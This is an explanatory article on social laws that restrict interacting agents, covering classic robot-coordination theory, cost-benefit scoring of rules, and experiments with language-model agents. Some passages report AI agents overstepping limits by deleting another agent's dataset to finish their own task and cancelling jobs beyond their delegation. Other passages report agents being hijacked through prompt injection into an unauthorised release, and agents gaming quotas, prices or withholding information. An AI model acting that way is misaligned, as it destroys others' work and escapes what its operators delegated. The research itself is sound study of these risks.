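# Restricting what interacting AI agents may do: what a rule achieves and what it costs

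## What it means to restrict the actions of interacting agents

In computer science, a social law is a set of restrictions on what agents in a shared environment may do, normally fixed before they start work. An agent is anything that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a task, such as a warehouse robot or a program in which a language model decides what to do next. The law is meant to stop agents from interfering with each other while leaving each able to do its own job. Researchers at the Weizmann Institute and Stanford developed the idea around 1990, mostly with mobile robots in mind, by analogy with the laws and customs people follow when sharing streets and queues.

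*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) considers a building that a Stanford project called Gofer planned to fill with about a hundred mobile robots. Members of the department would each program their own robot, much as they used their own workstations. A single robot could work there fairly easily, but with a hundred, paths cross, bottlenecks form, and one robot takes an object that another was coming to fetch.

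One remedy is to put a single programmer in charge of all the robots. Shoham and Tennenholtz thought this unrealistic because no one person would control every robot, and each new robot would require reprogramming the others. Another remedy is to let everyone program freely and settle conflicts as they arise, through a central controller or negotiation between the robots. But the controller may receive more requests than it can handle, or the robots may have to negotiate at every step. Shoham and Tennenholtz instead proposed a rule that every robot keeps to the right of the path. If all the robots obey, no two meet head-on, even without a controller or negotiation. Each programmer gives up plans that use the left side, but can assume that no robot will come toward theirs on the right.

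The rule does not settle who goes first where two paths cross, or who gets the only screwdriver. Shoham and Tennenholtz wanted to reduce the need for controllers and negotiation, not eliminate it. *Artificial Social Systems* (Moses and Tennenholtz, 1995) describes the same problem well beyond robotics. Its examples include a haulage firm whose branches schedule their trucks locally, and a large software project in which each programmer's code affects how the others' code behaves.

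### Actions, plans and constraints

An agent's state is everything that matters about its situation at a given moment, such as its position, its heading and what it is carrying. An action takes the agent from one state to another. When there are several agents, the result of an action also depends on what the others are doing. For example, a car that turns left at a junction may complete the turn or hit another car.

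A modeller can predict the result of that left turn exactly by specifying the position and action of every other car, but this takes an absurd amount of information. If the modeller leaves the other cars out, a collision is always a possible result and the prediction is nearly worthless. Shoham and Tennenholtz took a middle way by making the law in force part of the description of the action, so the prediction is that the car completes its turn, given certain traffic rules. They had set out this approach in a preliminary report, *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (1992).

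In their model a restriction, which they call a constraint, is a pair (*a*, *φ*) of an action *a* and a condition *φ* that is either true or false in each state. The constraint forbids *a* in every state where *φ* is true. For keeping right, the pair could be (drive forward, the robot is left of the centre line). A social law is a set of constraints with at most one for each action, so a designer with several grounds for forbidding an action joins them into one condition with "or".

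Let *T*(*s*, *a*, *L*) be the set of states an agent may reach by taking action *a* in state *s* under the law *L*. If *L* contains (*a*, *φ*) and *φ* is true in *s*, the action is forbidden and this set is empty. A plan assigns an action to every state, and it is legal if it never assigns a forbidden one. Doing nothing can count as an action, and a law can forbid that too. Prohibitions alone can therefore express duties. For example, a law can require an agent to put out a fire by forbidding every other action, including doing nothing.

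Moses and Tennenholtz add that the law in any such system should leave each agent at least one lawful action in every situation, and that each agent should be able to tell, from what it knows, which of its actions are lawful. A rule about giving way to robots from the right fails the second condition if a robot cannot sense other robots. Similarly, Shoham and Tennenholtz point out that a law against dumping garbage in public places assumes that agents can recognise both garbage and public places.

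The model also assumes that every agent is subject to the same constraints and that every agent obeys them. The first assumption is mostly a convenience, but Shoham and Tennenholtz expected the second to be harder to give up.

### Safety goals, liveness goals and useful laws

Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, distinguish two kinds of goal that a designer may have for a law. A safety goal is a condition that must always hold, such as that no two robots collide. A liveness goal is something an agent must remain able to achieve, such as reaching a given station. Not everything an agent might want should be a liveness goal. Moses and Tennenholtz mention getting on a bus without waiting in line. A law that imposes a queue deliberately removes this option, which lets slower or more polite passengers get a seat.

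A useful law secures both sorts of goal. Suppose there are two agents, and let *L*₁ and *L*₂ be the sets of plans that the law leaves open to each. The law is useful if

- for every safety goal, every combination of a plan from *L*₁ with a plan from *L*₂ satisfies it;
- for every liveness goal of agent 1, there is some plan in *L*₁ that achieves it whichever plan from *L*₂ the other agent follows, and likewise for agent 2 with the roles exchanged.

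Safety must hold whatever the agents lawfully do. Liveness requires only that an agent have one plan that works against any lawful behaviour by the other agent, because it chooses the plan without knowing what the other will do. The 1995 definition states only the liveness requirement explicitly. Certain states are designated "focal", and a law is useful if, from any focal state to any other, an agent has a legal plan that is certain to get it there.

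A two-lane corridor with a door at each end shows how the two conditions conflict. Robot A enters by the west door and must leave by the east door, and robot B must go the other way. With no law, B may swerve into either lane at any moment, so no plan guarantees that A will get across. Even standing still is unsafe for A, because B can run into it.

A law that forbids all movement, written (move, always), prevents every collision but also keeps either robot from ever reaching its door. It meets the safety goal but is not useful, and Shoham and Tennenholtz dismiss it briefly.

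Keeping right does better, but it is not enough on its own. A travels along the south lane and B along the north lane. If B turns round halfway, the south lane becomes its right-hand lane, and B can lawfully pull out in front of A. Adding the constraint (turn round, between the doors) prevents this. Each robot can then cross whatever the other does, since a robot that stalls does so in its own lane. Both can still choose when to set off, how fast to go and whether to pause.

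If the corridor had been one lane wide and both robots had already been inside, facing each other, no law would have let them pass. Moses and Tennenholtz suggest changing the environment in such cases, as towns do when they put in traffic lights or alter roads.

A problem may have several useful laws. Fernandez, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments*, put two agents in opposite corners of a grid of four squares and give each one point for reaching the other's corner. If the agents end up on the same square, they are stuck there and get nothing. Without a law, neither agent can guarantee itself more than zero. A law that permits only clockwise moves gets each agent its point, and so does a law that permits only anticlockwise moves. The designer must choose one direction for both agents, because they could collide if each chose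 its own.

### The trade-off between reliance and freedom

The corridor example shows a tradeoff that recurs throughout this subject. Shoham and Tennenholtz describe it from the perspective of an agent planning its actions. A stricter law lets the agent rely more on the effects of its actions, but leaves it fewer actions to choose from.

Let *L*′ be a tighter law than *L*, meaning that it forbids everything *L* forbids and perhaps more. The model then requires that *T*(*s*, *a*, *L*′) be contained in *T*(*s*, *a*, *L*). An action that is still lawful can have fewer possible results under the tighter law, and never has more, because the other agents have fewer ways to interfere. But there can also be fewer actions for which *T* is not empty, so the agent has fewer lawful choices. An agent therefore gains from the restrictions on others and loses from the restrictions on itself. Since the same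 constraints usually bind everyone, the designer cannot provide the gain without the loss.

Moses and Tennenholtz call the search for a good compromise between liberal and strict laws the golden mean problem. They point out that a very liberal law gives each agent many plans to choose from, but gives all the others the same freedom, so an agent that hoped to attain many goals may be sure of attaining only a few, and those inefficiently. Under a very strict law, plans rarely clash, but agents may still fail because they have too few options. Fernandez and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars limited to 10 miles per hour, which would disturb each other very little but wouldn't take their passengers far.

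The loosest law is the empty one, which forbids nothing and leaves every conflict to controllers and negotiation. The tightest dictates every move, and a single programmer in charge of all the robots is in effect writing such a law. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz give an example with robots on a circular track of *n* stations. If every robot must move clockwise at every step, the robots have no choices left to make, but no two can collide, and each can reach any station in a number of steps proportional to *n*. A robot whose destination is the station just behind it still has to go nearly all the way round.

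This law is useful in the technical sense and the ban on movement was not, although neither leaves a robot any choice. A designer therefore learns little from knowing only that a law is strict, and also needs to know what its restrictions achieve. This is central to the robot-grid traffic laws in the 1995 paper, which belong to the discussion of how tight a rule should be.

The word "convention" causes some confusion here. *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria* (Tennenholtz, 1998) defines a convention as a social law that leaves each agent exactly one action, and its example is keeping to the right of the road. Keeping right fits this definition when the only choice is which side to use, but over a whole journey it still leaves drivers free to choose their route, speed and departure time.

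### Conflict between agents and harm by one agent

Every restriction so far has dealt with agents that get in each other's way. Designers also restrict agents because a single agent can do damage on its own. The two kinds of restriction differ in whether they would still be needed if there were only one agent. A lone agent would not need a rule to keep right, but it would still need a rule against wiping the customer database. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction, and counts among multi-agent risks some hazards that are entirely absent when agents operate individually.

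A rule against conflict benefits the agents it binds, since each gains from the others' restraint. A rule against harm by one agent usually benefits only someone else, such as the owner of a database. The formal model can include such a rule as a safety goal, but it loses half of the trade-off, because tightening the rule no longer makes the agent's own actions more reliable.

Restricting each agent separately may not restrict what the agents can do together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that several agents together can show capabilities or goals that none of them has alone. For example, suppose one agent is allowed to read confidential files but not send mail, and another is allowed to send mail but not read the files. Neither can leak the files alone, but together they can if they exchange messages. A designer who checks each agent's permissions separately would approve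 both.

### Agents built on language models

The agents that now make these questions pressing are programs in which a language model picks the next action and the surrounding software carries it out. Many of them often run at once. *CoAgent* (2026) reports that Claude Code runs teams of sub-agents in parallel, that OpenAI's Codex and Cursor run agents in the background, and that Kimi Agent Swarm uses up to a hundred agents on one job. According to *Worse Together* (2026), different people's agents already share computing clusters and merge queues, where code changes wait to be added to a shared codebase.

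Agents can also interact without talking to each other. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines a link between agents as any channel through which one affects another, such as a written file. By that definition, two coding agents that work in the same repository are linked even if they have never exchanged a message, which puts them in the same position as Moses and Tennenholtz's programmers.

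Broad permissions also make it possible for a single agent to cause harm. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to install a package but finds the disk full. It clears the Downloads folder, deleting a large dataset that another agent has just finished fetching. Across 268 similar test cases and 17 models, the agent completed its own task while the task already running failed in 44.5% of runs. Xie and colleagues built a conflict into every case and let the agents act without asking for approval, so the figure doesn't estimate how often this happens in ordinary work. It does suggest that many current agents will remove something in their way if they have the power to do so.

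The full disk raises separate design questions about how to allocate space and which files an agent may delete. Reserving space for each agent would prevent the conflict, but an agent could still delete any file. If agents were forbidden to delete files they did not create, the dataset would be safe, but the package still would not fit.

Shared credentials can let an agent do more than it was assigned to do. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, describes an agent whose ticket covers one pipeline but whose service account can cancel any job in the software project. Kanchi distinguishes technical permission, meaning that the platform will not stop the agent, from delegation, meaning that somebody gave the agent the work. An agent that cancels another agent's job has technical permission to do so, but nobody delegated that action to it. Moses and Tennenholtz had drawn nearly the same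 distinction thirty years earlier, between the actions an agent is physically able to take and the smaller set that the law allows.

The gap is dangerous even when no second agent is competing for anything. Kanchi describes a case from the Cline software project, where an agent whose only task was to sort incoming issues shared credentials with the release pipeline. Someone compromised the agent through prompt injection, planting text that it took for instructions, which led to the unauthorised release of a package for a tool with millions of users.

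The form of the rules has also changed. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) contrasts older laws, which a program could process directly (an agent that enters the park must pay the fee), with the sentences developers now write into a model's instructions, such as that it must never cause harm. In the 1995 model, a condition is either true or false in every state, and forbidden actions are unavailable to an agent under the law. A sentence in the instructions leaves the action available, and somebody has to judge whether the condition holds. That can be hard even for a narrow rule. In one of Xie and colleagues' tests, an agent has the privileges to stop another program, but it cannot tell from those privileges whose program it is, which it needs to know to follow a rule against stopping other people's programs.

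## Deciding whether a rule is the right remedy

A rule is worth having if it prevents more loss than it causes and no other remedy would prevent the same loss while causing less. To judge that, a designer needs to know which actions clash, how often they clash and how much loss each clash causes.

### Listing the clashes

The designer starts by listing everything that more than one agent can use or change, such as disks, accounts, processors and the request quotas of outside services. For each item, the designer works out which pairs of actions interfere. Two agents can safely read the same file, but if one deletes it, the other cannot finish reading. Two actions of the same kind can also interfere, as when two downloads fill a disk that had room for only one.

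Checking pairs of action types is quicker than checking pairs of agents. Twenty agents make 190 pairs, and forty make 780. If all the agents choose from the same ten types of action, there are only 55 pairs to check, including each type paired with itself, and adding more agents doesn't change that number.

Whether two actions clash can depend on the circumstances. Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, give the example of a couple with one car. On weekdays each spouse's best plan is to drive to work, but they cannot both do so. At weekends the wife drives to a baseball game, which clears the garage for her husband's carpentry. A rule against her taking the car would prevent the weekday clash but leave both of them worse off at weekends.

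Estimates of how often agents clash have to come from agents doing ordinary work, for example from logs that record when one agent's action undid or blocked another's. Tests built to provoke conflict, such as Xie and colleagues', cannot provide these estimates. The losses from a clash include time spent on repairs, repeated work and waiting, as well as anything that can't be recovered. Formal measures of these losses exist, but a rough count of lost hours is enough for a first decision.

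### A break-even example

The figures in this example are invented. Twenty agents each take 1,000 actions a day, or 20,000 in total. If 2% of these end in a collision, there are 400 collisions. Each collision wastes 15 minutes of agent time, so the agents lose 100 hours a day.

A proposed rule would make a tenth of the actions wait one minute each, adding 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours, of waiting a day. The rule would prevent 90% of the collisions and so save 90 hours, for a net gain of about 57 hours a day.

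In general, a rule of this kind pays if

*p* × *e* × *c* > *d* × *w*

where *p* is the share of actions that collide, *e* the share of collisions the rule prevents, *c* the cost of one collision, *d* the share of actions the rule delays and *w* the length of the delay. Here the left side is 0.02 × 0.9 × 15 = 0.27 minutes per action and the right side is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 minutes. The two sides are equal when *p* is 0.1 / (0.9 × 15), or about 0.0074. The rule therefore loses once the collision rate is below about 0.74%, which is 148 collisions a day.

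The average loss per collision can obscure a rare, severe one. At a collision rate of 0.5%, there are 100 collisions a day, and the rule saves 22.5 hours but uses 33. If one of those collisions destroyed 20 hours of work, the expected saving would rise to about 40 hours, which is more than the rule uses.

The number of agents also matters, because collisions happen between pairs. If every pair collides equally often, about 2.1 times a day in the example, going from twenty agents to forty would roughly quadruple the collisions but only double the number of actions that the rule delays. With eight agents, the rule would produce a slight net loss, and it would produce a net benefit from nine upward. A designer who tests a rule on a handful of agents could therefore reject one that would help a larger group.

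Some rules, however, slow each agent down more as the group grows. Shoham and Tennenholtz consider giving every robot its own time slot, so that only one moves at a time. With *m* robots, a journey then takes about *m* times as long as it would for a robot on its own. In a group of twenty, each robot would stand still most of the time, even with no other robot nearby.

### Coordinators and negotiation

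With the one-minute rule in place, the delays and the remaining collisions still take up about 43 hours a day, so an alternative has to take up less time than that.

One alternative is a central coordinator that approves every action. Requests grow only in proportion to the number of agents, but the coordinator has a fixed capacity. If it handles one request at a time around the clock, 20,000 requests a day leave it 4.3 seconds for each, and doubling the number of agents to forty would leave it 2.2 seconds. Queues build up well before the coordinator reaches full capacity. Zlotkin and Rosenschein prefer to avoid a central decision maker for this reason, and because its failure would stop the whole system.

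A coordinator works better than a rule when there are few requests and the right answer depends on facts nobody could have written into a rule, such as which of two jobs has become urgent. A coordinator can also catch mistakes. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several ways of organising a group, across 260 configurations with matched computing budgets. Agents working independently amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a coordinator checked their work. On financial analysis, centrally coordinated agents did 80.8% better than a single agent. On planning tasks whose steps depended on each other, every kind of group did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%.

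Kim and colleagues studied agents collaborating on one task, so these figures show the overhead of coordinating agents and provide little evidence about collisions. They do suggest that for some work, using only one agent avoids conflict with the least overhead.

Agents can also settle clashes among themselves. If they cannot tell which actions will clash, each has to consult the other 19 before every action, for a total of 380,000 enquiries a day. Forty agents would need about 1.56 million. If they can see a clash coming, they need to talk in only 400 cases a day. Negotiation that prevented all of these clashes would be better than the rule as long as each settlement took less than 6.5 minutes of the agents' time.

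Negotiation therefore suits rare, foreseeable clashes, especially if the best solution varies. The couple with one car could agree that the husband drives his wife to work and then carries on to his own job. A rule about whose turn it is to have the car would not produce that plan. But agents may misstate what they need. Two cars at a junction can guess each other's destination from their lanes, but not how urgent the other's trip is. Zlotkin and Rosenschein analysed two mechanisms for such cases and found the stricter one more stable but less efficient than the more tolerant one.

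### Isolation, prices and quotas

Isolation prevents clashes by giving each agent its own copy of the environment, but somebody has to merge the results. In the invented example, isolation that prevented every collision would be better than the rule if creating and merging the copies took less than 130 minutes per agent per day. Staying under that limit should be easy for twenty separate data analyses and harder for agents editing the same program. Isolation does not work for a bank balance, because the agents would all be spending the same money.

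Isolation can also be selective. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which language-model agents decided how much to contribute to a common fund. Cooperation rose from 0.19 to 0.85 when agents could track each other's reputations and cut links to those that did not contribute.

A quota limits how much of a resource each agent may use. If twenty agents share 100 units of computing power, a quota of five each guarantees that their total use stays within the supply, but it wastes units whenever some agents need none and others need ten. A price doesn't forbid any use, and it lets an agent with an urgent job pay for more, so the operator doesn't need to know in advance which jobs will be urgent. Both need an account for each agent, and a price also has to be high enough to change what the agents do.

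Abdullah X (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, ran a test in which four agents shared 100 units of computing power. Each agent saw what all four tasks needed and made one request. If the requests totalled more than 100 units, the system scaled them down in proportion. Agents running on GPT-4.1 Mini that were told to maximise their own payoff reached an efficiency of 0.997 without a cap, so a rule could have improved efficiency very little.

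The same model did worse when told to maximise everyone's welfare, with an efficiency of 0.825. In that condition, a cap of 30 units per agent raised efficiency to 0.958 if the agents did not know the number and to 0.903 if they did. Congestion pricing, which makes capacity more expensive when demand is high, raised it to 0.968. Abdullah X compared these figures only after the main analysis and presents the comparison as a hypothesis to test.

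Across all the models in the welfare condition, showing agents the cap also led some that needed less than 30 units to ask for exactly 30. This happened in 16 of 256 decisions, compared with 2 when the number was hidden. Adding an instruction to request only what the task needed eliminated this.

Agents can exploit prices as well. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) let agents pay a fee to guarantee their place in a queue for cheap processors. Some agents repeatedly captured the cheap capacity, leaving others with slow service or service they could not afford. A designer who introduces a price may still need a rule limiting what agents can buy.

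Payments between agents did better in a broader comparison. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, put six models into four social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do better if all cooperate. Every agent was told to maximise its own points. On a scale where 0 is the result if everyone is selfish and 100 the result if everyone cooperates, the averages were:

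| Mechanism | Average result |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| New partners each round, with information on their past conduct | 23 to 32 |
| Repeated play with the same partners | 59 |
| A mediator that agents may let decide for them | 70 |
| Contracts with payments between agents | 80 |

None of these mechanisms forbids anything, and Tewolde and colleagues did not test a rule that does. In these games, a law against the selfish move would score 100 by definition if the agents could not break it. Contracts and mediators are therefore more attractive where a designer cannot enforce a prohibition or cannot say in advance which move is harmful. But contracts require that agents have something to pay each other with, and weaker models had trouble with contracts in a simpler coordination game.

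### Experiments with a common resource

A direct test is to give language-model agents a resource they can exhaust and see whether they manage without rules. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) does this with a simulation called GovSim. In one version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit, so the group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely. If the stock falls below five tons, the fishery collapses.

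Piatti and colleagues tried fifteen models on this and two equivalent problems. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource alive for twelve months in 53.3% of runs, and many of the others never did. Letting agents talk to each other reduced overuse by 21%. Prompting them to consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did also helped, although nobody imposed a limit. But these informal arrangements were fragile. When a newcomer interested only in its own profit joined four established agents, GPT-4o's survival rate fell to 33.3%.

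Those models are now old, but a study found that newer ones still fail when supplies are tight. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four copies of a GPT, Gemini or Grok model drew electricity from a reserve that refills itself. The agents could not communicate and had no rules, and each was told to keep its own supply running. All three models preserved the reserve when the agents' combined demand did not exceed its maximum refill rate. When demand was 10% or 20% above that rate, they overdrew the reserve and cut their own later supply.

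Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even purely self-interested users would have preserved the reserve if they had given enough weight to later rounds. A cap on withdrawals might also have preserved it, but the experiment did not include one.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) compared groups with and without rules. Five agents shared a fishery for twelve rounds, and each needed seven units a round to stay in the game. In half the groups, agents could propose laws as short computer programs, which took effect if a majority voted for them. Eight models played each condition five times.

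When the lake could supply 50 units a round and groups needed 35, 52.5% of groups without laws lasted to the end without anyone starving, compared with 75.0% of groups with laws. The evidence for this gain is weak, because the *p*-value rose from 0.035 to 0.211 after correction for the number of comparisons. When supply only just matched need over the whole game, 5% of groups succeeded with or without laws. When supply fell to 28 units a round, no group succeeded without laws and 2.5% did with them.

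The agents struggled partly because they had to pass the laws themselves. They most often proposed limits on catches, and 35.4% of these proposals passed. When the preview shown to voters named a member to be expelled, only 1.6% of proposals passed, even though the lake could not feed five agents in the harshest condition. A designer could impose a rule without a vote, but the shortage would remain. Giving the community a starting fund of 100 units raised success in that condition from 2.5% to 27.5%, mostly because agents shared the fund and expelled nobody. When there is not enough to go round, adding to the supply can help more than adding another rule.

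Together, the two studies suggest that agents need rules least when a resource is plentiful and are worst at making their own rules when it is scarce. The case for imposing a rule from outside is strongest between these extremes, when the agents could save the resource by using less of it but don't. Neither study tested this situation.

### Whether well-behaved agents still need shared rules

Several authors argue that making each agent safe is not enough. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, hold that individually well-behaved agents can still do collective harm when they share finite resources. *Institutional AI* (2026) proposes that safety research look beyond the training of single models to the roles and incentives in the whole system, and to who can observe the agents and hold them accountable.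 *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) treats institutions as the conditions in which a group develops its abilities, not only as constraints on individual agents. It would let humans decide the group's objectives and acceptable risks, and it calls for experiments comparing different arrangements.

The simplest argument for this view is a thought experiment in which two robots meet in a corridor. Both may try to avoid a collision and still swerve into each other, unless they share a rule or can communicate.

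Abdullah X's welfare condition tests the claim, unlike most of the experiments above, whose agents were instructed to look after themselves. In that condition, some agents reasoned that serving the whole system justified asking for more than their own task needed, and when several did so, the allocation got worse.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested groups of ten agents that did not even have to compete for resources. Each agent held information that others needed, could share it without any loss to itself, and had instructions to maximise the group's revenue. Groups using OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% as many tasks as perfect cooperation would have allowed. When software automatically answered every request for information, they reached 95%. The agents could evidently do the work but had been withholding information from each other.

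The same experiment is also evidence that not every model needs a rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% with only the instruction to cooperate. An explicit protocol (request what you need, send what others request, submit finished tasks at once) raised its output by only 2% but doubled GPT-5-mini's. A small payment for each piece of information shared nearly tripled o3's output but made little difference to Claude Sonnet 4's. A rule that is valuable with one model may add little but overhead with another, so a designer who changes the model should estimate the benefit again.

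There is also a theoretical limit on how far rules can make up for agents' indifference to each other. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* cites a proof about agents whose contracts cannot cover every eventuality. If such agents care only about themselves, no mechanism can fully close the gap between what they achieve and the best they could achieve together. Agents that also give weight to the group's welfare can close it. This does not show that well-meaning agents can do without rules, and Abdullah X's agents did worse when they tried to serve everyone.

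## Measuring what a restriction gains and what it costs

In the break-even example, the only benefit was fewer collisions and the only cost was the minutes agents spent waiting. Most restrictions also have other costs, which fall on different people.

Suppose an operator rules that no coding agent may change the structure of a shared database until a person has approved the change. An agent whose task needs a new column may have to store the data somewhere less suitable or give up, and one that asks for approval on Friday evening may wait until Monday. These lost options and delays make up the cost of constraint, which falls on the agents and the people they work for. The operator bears the enforcement cost, which includes the reviewer's hours and the software that blocks unapproved changes. The engineering cost is the work of building the rule into the agents and the database and revising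 it when either changes.

A rule may cost little to enforce but a lot to comply with, or the reverse. In *Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms*, Alechina, Logan and Perelli (2025) point out that controlling access to an open-air concert may cost more than controlling access to a metro station, and that a ban on smoking in public costs a non-smoker nothing but may cost a smoker a good deal. A rule is uneconomic if enforcement costs too much, and users may stay away from the system if compliance does.

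The strictest rule can require the least engineering. On the circular track that Fitoussi and Tennenholtz describe, a robot that must always move clockwise does not need to know where the others are. A rule that let robots stop or turn back would have to depend on whether the neighbouring stations were free, so every robot would need sensors.

### Why counting forbidden actions misleads

The number of actions a law forbids is the easiest thing to measure about it. Shi and Naumov (2025), in *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems*, look for laws with as few bans as possible. In their example, three factories share a river. Each must dump waste once every three days, and the fish die if all three dump on the same day. A law that gives each factory its own day needs six bans, two for each factory. A law that bans factory A on day 1, B on day 2 and C on day 3 also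 protects the fish, but it needs only three bans and lets each factory choose between two days.

Counting bans works here because the longer law forbids everything the shorter one does, and more. Counting is misleading when two laws forbid different things. For example, banning factory A on all three days would also save the fish with three bans, but A could no longer operate.

The count also depends on how the designer describes the actions. A ban on writing to a folder is one restriction if "write to the folder" is a single action, but 500 if the model lists each of the folder's 500 files separately, even though the agents lose the same thing either way. The count is also a poor measure of delay and enforcement work. A rule that every action needs approval will delay agents more than fifty bans on things they never do, and a ban that requires the operator to read every message can take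 more work to enforce than a hundred bans handled by a permission setting.

A designer can correct for some of this by weighting the bans. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2015), which concerns rules for a single controller, assigns a penalty to each disallowed action and, in one version, adds up the penalties over all the states of the system. A ban that nobody minds can then have a penalty of zero. But these totals are only useful for comparing rules. If two rules both achieve the designer's goal, one with a penalty of 6 is better than one with a penalty of 8, but the designer can't tell from either number whether the goal justifies the restrictions.

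It can also help to measure different costs separately. *Multi-weighted Reachability Games and Their Application to Permissiveness* (2023) uses one total, the penalty, for the moves a rule blocks and another for the cost of the route the system takes to its goal. In its worked example, blocking nothing has no penalty, but the system may never reach the goal. The lowest penalty that guarantees arrival is 2, and the lowest route cost that can be guaranteed with that penalty is 16. A designer who has both figures can ask whether blocking more moves would guarantee a lower route cost.

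Counting forbidden actions is most defensible when nobody can estimate the cost of each ban separately. In *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws*, Wu, Huang and Wang (2026) assume that each agent loses a fixed amount per forbidden action, so an agent with a unit cost of 3 and four forbidden actions loses 12. They argue that agents can more easily give a rough average than a separate figure for every action, and they leave more general costs to future work. The assumption is reasonable if the bans are similar. But if all three factories had the same unit cost, closing factory A would count as the same loss as taking one day from each.

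### Subtracting costs from benefits

Thomas Ågotnes and Michael Wooldridge proposed a more complete score in 2010. Their model describes a system as a set of states and transitions, where a transition is a possible step from one state to the next. A law removes some of the transitions but must leave at least one way out of every state. The designer gives a value to each property that the system should have and a cost to the removal of each transition. The worth of a law *L* is then

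*u*(*L*) = *v*(*L*) − *c*(*L*)

where *v*(*L*) is the summed value of the properties that hold when the law is in force, and *c*(*L*) is the summed cost of the transitions it removes.

Ågotnes (2012), in *Social Laws for Multi-Agent Systems*, works through an example in which a system transmits messages. It can be ready to send, it can have sent a message, or it can have received one. Four things can go wrong. The sender can sit idle, the channel can hold on to a message or lose it, and the receiver can hang after a message arrives. Correcting the idle sender costs 2, the hanging receiver 4, the stuck message 38 and the lost message 70. The designer has these wishes:

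| Property | Value |
|---|---|
| It is possible for a message to arrive and the system to be ready again later | 110 |
| Whenever a message arrives, the system later becomes ready | 15 |
| The system keeps becoming ready again | 15 |
| The system keeps returning to the "sent" state | 18 |
| Every message sent arrives | 10 |
| Whenever the system is ready, it later sends a message and then becomes ready again | 23 |
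| Messages keep arriving, and the system becomes ready after each | 25 |

Without a law, the system has only the property worth 110, so doing nothing scores 110. There are sixteen possible combinations of corrections, including none. These are the most informative:

| Faults corrected | Value | Cost | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| Idle sender | 110 | 2 | 108 |
| Hanging receiver | 125 | 4 | 121 |
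| Idle sender, hanging receiver | 143 | 6 | 137 |
| Idle sender, hanging receiver, stuck message | 181 | 44 | 137 |
| Stuck message, lost message | 120 | 108 | 12 |
| All four | 216 | 114 | 102 |

Correcting only the sender and the receiver costs 6 and scores 137. Correcting all four faults secures all seven properties, but it costs 114 and scores 102, which is 8 less than having no law. The number of restrictions does not predict the score, since laws that remove exactly two transitions score anywhere from 12 to 137.

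The example also shows why a designer cannot score restrictions one at a time. On its own, correcting the idle sender costs 2 and gains nothing, because the receiver can still hang and stop everything. A designer who tested each restriction separately would therefore reject it. Once the receiver works, the same correction gains 18 for the same cost.

Two laws, with costs of 6 and 44, tie for first place because preventing stuck messages adds 38 to both value and cost. A designer who doubts the cost estimates has a reason to choose the law that costs 6. If every cost were 50% higher, that law would lose 3 points and the other would lose 22.

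The best choice depends on the designer's values as much as on the costs. With the other three faults corrected, preventing lost messages costs 70 and adds only 35 in value. The gain is small partly because the designer values the arrival of every message at 10. If the designer valued it above 45, correcting all four faults would be the best choice.

Ågotnes treats the cost of removing a transition as an implementation cost, which fits enforcement and engineering. *Synthesizing Optimal Social Laws for Strategical Agents via Bayesian Mechanism Design* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) keeps the formula but treats the cost as a loss to the agent that controls the transition. Only that agent knows the size of the loss, and it may misstate it. A designer who wants to count both kinds of cost has to express them in the same unit, such as hours or money, and add them. If the designer has listed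 an option among the desired properties, losing it already lowers *v*(*L*), so it should not also raise *c*(*L*), because that would count the loss twice.

Another weakness is that the formula adds the losses from each restriction as if they were independent. An agent that can use either of two printers loses little when a law forbids one of them, but a great deal when it forbids both. Adding the two small losses would underestimate the loss from forbidding both.

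### Combining costs across agents

Alechina and colleagues let the designer assign a cost to a whole set of prohibitions, which handles the case of the printers. They give each prohibition of a particular action for a particular agent its own cost, and describe several ways of combining these costs. The designer can take the total, the largest combined cost to any one agent, or the cost of the single costliest prohibition. Their printed formula for the second option groups costs by action, but their stated aim is to keep the costs from falling on only a few agents, which requires grouping them by agent.

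The choice can decide which law wins. In this invented example, each of three laws would prevent the same conflict:

| Law | Total | Heaviest burden | Costliest prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent loses one action, worth 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Three agents lose one action each, worth 5 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| One agent loses three actions, each worth 4 | 12 | 12 | 4 |

Each law is best on one measure. The total is the natural measure if one company owns all the agents, or if those that gain can compensate those that lose. The heaviest burden on any one agent matters more when the agents have different owners, any of whom might leave.

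Alechina and colleagues suggest measuring a restriction by its costliest prohibition when it applies to large numbers of agents, as a quarantine does, and the designer cares how severe it is but not who bears it. But this measure stays the same whether a rule covers ten agents or ten thousand, so it cannot help a designer decide how widely to apply the rule.

### Combining costs over time

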